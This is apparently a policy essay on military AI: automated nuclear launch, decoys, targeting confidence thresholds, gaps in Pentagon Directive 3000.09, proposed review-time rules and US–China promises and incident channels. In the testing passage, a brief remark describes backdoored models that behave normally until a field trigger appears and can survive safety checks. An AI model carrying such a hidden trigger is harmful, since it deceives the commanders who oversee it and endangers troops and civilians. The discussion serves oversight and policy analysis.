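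James Johnson raised doubts about decision support in 2020 and developed the argument in a book, *AI and the Bomb* (2023). Rendall and colleagues report that he points to the dead hand as a precedent for automated launch, and that he expects automated launch to appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. He and Horowitz agree on this point. Johnson is less hopeful about the machines themselves, because they learn partly from human data and so carry the biases of the states and engineers that build them.

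Users may also never reach Horowitz's third stage. People learn how far to trust a tool by seeing it succeed and fail, but a warning officer may serve a whole career without seeing a real attack. Hegseth's rule that soldiers should have new commercial models within 30 days also means that a tool may change before its users have learned its faults. The rule doesn't cover nuclear warning, but it covers many of the intelligence tools that Shanahan worries about.

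### Geist on deception

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, rejects many pessimists' assumption that AI will make hidden forces visible. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI can increase uncertainty in war as easily as reduce it, because the side hiding its forces can use AI too. Software that can recognize a missile launcher on radar can also help design a convincing decoy.

The table of launchers shows that if decoys and false signals cut the attacker's success rate against each launcher from 99 to 90 percent, a country with ten launchers would have a 65 percent chance of keeping at least one, up from 10 percent. Deception is also much cheaper than building another 90 launchers, so it suits a poor country with a small arsenal.

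But relying on decoys makes Horowitz's condition harder to meet. A government can count its missiles, but it can't easily learn whether its decoys still fool the enemy. A rumour, even a false one, that American software had learned to tell real launchers from fakes could quickly destroy the government's confidence in its decoys. If a country's own sensors face the same tricks, it will also find it harder to tell a false alarm from a real one.

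### Which arsenals are exposed

Russia and the United States each have somewhat fewer than 800 strategic launchers, according to Kimball. This puts them beyond the bottom row of the table, so they have the least need of an automated trigger. China has about 550 by the same count, including silos it has not filled. SIPRI's researchers think China is expanding its arsenal partly because it doubts that its older, smaller force could survive advanced American conventional weapons. They also list China among the states that usually store warheads apart from their launchers, which slows any launch. But the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards launching on warning.

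France and Britain have about 96 strategic launchers between them, all missile tubes on submarines, but each country can count on having only one boat at sea. Their deterrents depend on nobody being able to find those boats, so a breakthrough in tracking submarines would hurt them more than it would hurt Russia, which also has hundreds of missiles on land.

SIPRI's researchers consider the smaller and less varied forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea the most exposed. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and usually keeps its warheads apart from its launchers, which gives it some protection against a hasty launch. Pakistan has made no such promise, faces a larger conventional army, and has only minutes of warning. North Korea has the strongest motive to launch quickly, because its leader has to fear an attack aimed at him personally. In 2022 it passed a law providing for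 an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system, though the law doesn't specify whether officers or machines would carry out the strike. The joint American and Israeli air campaign of 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, giving North Korean planners a recent example of an attack on a country's leader.

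## Can rivals limit the race?

North Korea's 2022 law commits it in advance to strike automatically, but a government can also commit in advance to stop. It can do much of this alone by deciding before a war what confidence level its software must reach, what conditions make it halt, and how long an officer has to check its output. Other limits help only if a rival adopts them too, and neither side can see how the other's headquarters makes decisions.

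### Limits set before the fight

A confidence threshold is the lowest probability at which software may put a target forward for a strike. Commanders can calculate it from the earlier judgment about launchers and buses. If hitting a bus is *c* times as bad as hitting a launcher is good, a strike is worthwhile only when the probability *p* that the object is a launcher satisfies *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). The threshold is about 83 percent if *c* is 5 and about 95 percent if *c* is 20. Lawyers and senior commanders have months to argue over *c* in peacetime. If they don't settle it then, a tired officer in effect picks it when a launcher appears on the screen.

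The threshold protects people only if the scores are accurate, meaning that about 95 of every 100 objects scored at 95 percent really are launchers. Scores tend to become less accurate when conditions change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, says in a 2026 paper that Maven's image software was first trained mainly on footage of Afghanistan. When the Pentagon used it to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022, it performed badly until engineers added pictures of Ukraine. Software of this kind gives no reliable warning when conditions differ from those it was trained on.

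Automatic halts work best with triggers that don't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability. A system could stop when a data feed cuts out, when two independent sensors disagree, or when a record is too old. A rule requiring a dated image check from the past year before any building entered the target list would probably have forced somebody to look again at the school in Minab. The Pentagon already requires one halt for autonomous weapons, which must finish an engagement within a set time and area, or else stop or ask an operator.

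One side can also stop a flash war without the enemy's agreement by halting its own responses. In the earlier jamming example, if one side's software has to wait for an officer after the fifth response, the jamming levels off at about 2.5 times its original strength instead of reaching 237 times, because the other side has nothing stronger to respond to. The cautious side may have to put up with that jamming for a while, which is a real but limited disadvantage.

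But people have to understand how the halt works. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in March 2003, the US Army told crews to keep launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. According to ARI, the accident that killed the American F/A-18 pilot happened after a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without knowing or remembering that the software would then engage by itself.

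Testing can catch some of these faults. ARI wants Congress to require suppliers to show, before they win a contract, how robust their system is and where it is known to fail. This would help with weak training data, but tested systems would still need halts because tests can miss deliberate sabotage. An enemy can tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears in the field, and researchers have found that such hidden behaviour can survive the usual safety checks.

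### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The main American rules on machines and the use of force are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. According to the department's summary, designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what a person has selected.

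Maven is neither, because it doesn't fire anything. A drone that finds a rocket launcher and attacks it without human approval falls under the directive, and its developers may need approval from senior officials. If Maven finds the same launcher, ranks the weapons and recommends a battery, and an officer approves after a few seconds, the weapon is an ordinary gun and a person has selected the target. The directive's rules for autonomous weapons don't apply, even though the officer may contribute very little to the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, trace this gap to the presumption that software which only advises leaves human judgment intact. They argue that this presumption is flawed because the software narrows the options before a person sees them.

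They would extend the directive to decision support. For each engagement that relied on AI for its target, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable. Operators would review every AI-generated target at every stage, the system would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as they review weapons. These records would make it possible to reconstruct a mistake like the one at Minab, although the reasoning that a language model writes down isn't always what produced its answer.

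Full review appears feasible even at the pace of the war with Iran. If a thousand targets each need five minutes of checking at each of the six steps in the kill chain, the work takes 500 hours, which about 63 officers on eight-hour shifts could do in a day. They would need training and access to the original intelligence, and more officers would be needed because some steps take much longer than five minutes. Even several times that number would be small for a military with more than 100,000 Maven users.

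ARI instead proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences with no time to spare, such as guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, would be exempt. ARI chose five seconds because people need roughly three to form a basic picture of a situation and gain little from having more than about seven. Some of the research behind these numbers tested drivers in automated cars, who face a simpler problem than deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher or a bus.

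The proposed five-second minimum is only about a quarter of the time the Israeli officer spent on each of Lavender's recommendations. ARI says the Patriot crew had under ten seconds before it hit the Tornado, while other accounts say about a minute. Either way, the crew had more than five seconds and still fired. ARI accepts that officers also need training and screens that show the basis for a recommendation. Its rule wouldn't cover Maven, where a person already approves each strike, unless Congress applied the minimum to targets that software recommends.

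The politics are unsettled. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews afterwards. The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what he would do if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that commanders remain accountable, which addresses part of Gallego's concern. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

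Congress may write the rules itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June, which covers both autonomous weapons and military AI. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The bill would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but not for choosing nuclear targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to make the most of these technologies, and the office that would have to do the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

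The House version gives the Pentagon much more freedom, and in mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If they can't agree, the ideas will probably return. The Senate text closely follows a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the committee in January because the Democrats won both chambers.

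### Does caution help a careless enemy?

The standard objection to limits is that an enemy won't obey American law, and an army that waits for an officer's approval could lose to one that doesn't. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some senior American military leaders have said that the country may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

How much an army would lose by accepting a limit depends on the limit. If launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average, fewer than three in a thousand leave during a five-second pause. ARI quotes Scharre as saying that for many weapons a person can stay in the loop "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay", because the person only has to authorise the target and the missile steers itself. Longer reviews let more targets escape, but they also prevent wasted shots. If the earlier table of hits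 is roughly right, an army would keep the full 15-minute review out of self-interest against all but the most fleeting targets, even if its enemy had no scruples.

An enemy that lets its software fire without review also has a weakness to exploit. The software will fire at decoys, and the more predictable it is, the easier it is to fool.

The objection is much stronger in two cases. One is defence against missiles and drone swarms, where there may be no time for anyone to approve each shot. Most proposals sensibly exempt it, since the targets are usually easy to distinguish from civilian vehicles and shooting them down kills few people. The other is a jammed battlefield. A drone that has lost contact with its operator must either carry on alone or give up, and an army whose drones all give up lets the enemy stop them all by jamming. ARI considers this the best military argument for autonomy,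 but also the situation in which a mistake is most dangerous, because nobody can call the drone back. Limits on area, time and type of target are a fair compromise. For example, a drone might be allowed to attack only tanks in one valley for the next 20 minutes.

### What governments have promised each other

Caution puts a military at less of a disadvantage if its rival is cautious too, so governments have tried to make promises to each other. None of the promises below is legally binding.

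| Promise | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | A general call for responsible military AI | Joined | Joined |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Testing, training, and the ability to switch systems off | Led it | Did not join |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | A "blueprint for action" | Joined | Did not join |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joined | Joined |
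| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles for military AI | Did not join | Did not join |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Announced it | Reported it in vaguer terms |

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries backed the documents from the summits in The Hague and Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 at the A Coruña summit backed its document. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared falling behind their adversaries.

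The United States initiated the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Their promises include testing systems rigorously and guarding against automation bias. An early draft would have kept humans in control of nuclear decisions, but Washington dropped that clause. Most of the signatories are American allies and partners, so the declaration does little to limit the rivals that American planners worry about. Hegseth's January 2026 order also fits the declaration badly, because it lists testing as a possible blocker.

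The United Nations has made slow progress. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but there is none. The talks work by consensus, so any large military power can block a text. Like the American directive, they deal with weapons and leave out decision support. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which calls for human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

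The most important promise came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They could agree partly because neither side wanted to give that decision to a machine anyway. The promise covers only the final decision, so software could still detect the attack, estimate its size and recommend a response.

President Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for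 "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Neither government has defined a major military action, or how much a person must do to count as involved, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. A general who approves a list of a thousand software-generated targets with one signature would arguably satisfy Bessent's wording. Before the summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, so that the two countries couldn't use the same words to justify different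 amounts of autonomy.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Agreements about accidents

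Governments may find it easier to agree on what to do when something goes wrong. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed one another, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. The two navies also met regularly to review recent incidents. The agreement did not require either navy to give up ships or weapons, and it stayed in force through the tense years of the early 1980s.

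Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that governments write a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces, and a procedure for telling the other side when one malfunctions. A patrol drone that turns sharply towards a frigate might be attacking, avoiding a fishing boat, or suffering from a software fault. If both navies know that patrol drones turn away at two kilometres, the frigate's captain can infer much more from one that keeps coming. The agreement would reduce the number of puzzling events that a fast headquarters has to interpret, though it wouldn't slow any headquarters down.

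The proposal has not been put into practice, but Washington and Beijing have taken up part of the idea. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026). The essay treats these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary acts such as notification and dialogue that lower the risk of an unintended war. It also mentions, without details, that a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between the two countries during the campaign against Iran. Chinese military writers have long worried that new technology makes escalation harder to manage, so both sides have a reason to want the channel.

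Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree which ones to pass on. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel, though American officials proposed it for national security incidents. Jiang wants a separate military hotline, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate before anyone intervenes. Neither government seems to have announced that even the general channel is open.

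A call also has to be believable. Suppose American officials think a cyber incident at a naval fuel depot in Guam is equally likely to be a Chinese accident or a deliberate Chinese attack. If Beijing would call after 80 percent of accidents, but would also call and falsely claim an accident after 40 percent of attacks, a call raises the chance that it was an accident only from 50 to 67 percent. If Beijing would also shut the program down and hand over its records whenever it called about a real accident, but might do so after only 5 percent of attacks, a call with those steps raises the chance to 94 percent. The channel is much more useful if the two sides agree in advance on what evidence should come with a call.

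### Why nobody can count software

The older nuclear treaties worked because missiles are large and slow to build. Satellites can photograph silos. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026.

An inspector can't verify limits on a targeting program, because engineers can copy it in minutes, change it overnight and show the inspector a different version. Examining the weapon itself may not help either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how soldiers use them. A military could therefore break a promise to limit autonomy by changing one software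 setting.

The human reviewer's role is even harder to check. A log might record that an officer approved a target at 14:05, but not whether the officer compared two satellite images or clicked without looking. Timing the process from outside doesn't help much either. Suppose spies learn that a headquarters takes 15.5 minutes from sighting to strike. In the earlier model of a 60-minute cycle, it could have reached the same total by making its machine-assisted work 90 times faster and keeping the full 15-minute review, or by making that work only ten times faster and cutting the review to 11 minutes.

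Real inspection would mean showing a rival the logs, data and targeting rules, and a rival who has seen those rules knows how to fool them. According to War on the Rocks, governments also hesitate to limit military AI because they are unsure how useful it will become. A treaty that capped decision speed or set a minimum review time for both sides therefore has poor prospects for now.

Governments can sometimes check the physical conditions that give people time to decide, though. If a country stores its warheads apart from its launchers, its crews need hours to put them together, and no software can shorten that to seconds. Satellites and spies might notice trucks moving warheads out of storage. This arrangement suits countries whose stores and launchers would survive a first strike, which is another reason to invest in shelters and dispersal.

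### Promises that keep themselves

Some measures don't need inspection because a government that breaks them hurts itself. For example, a captain who ignores agreed signals at sea risks his own ship. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked for the same reason, and American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid being misread.

Rivals can also share safety methods. In 1962 an American defence official, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about coded locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority, partly in the hope that the Soviets would adopt them. The United States lost nothing if a Soviet officer couldn't launch a weapon alone. Bessent expects the new dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and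 competition* (2026). Advice on testing warning software for false alarms would serve American interests even if China gave nothing back, but advice that also made Chinese targeting more accurate would not.

A promise to keep the full human review falls between the two groups. Without inspection, it holds if both governments see the competition as a stag hunt, in which each prefers shared caution to a lead, but fails if either sees it as a prisoner's dilemma.

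A promise to leave nuclear command networks alone is harder to classify. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whose proposals appeared alongside Jiang's, would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. In peacetime each side gains from keeping such a rule, because a rival that suddenly loses contact with its missiles may fire them. In a war over Taiwan, if the network that controls China's nuclear weapons also directed attacks on American ships, American commanders would have a strong reason to break the rule within hours.
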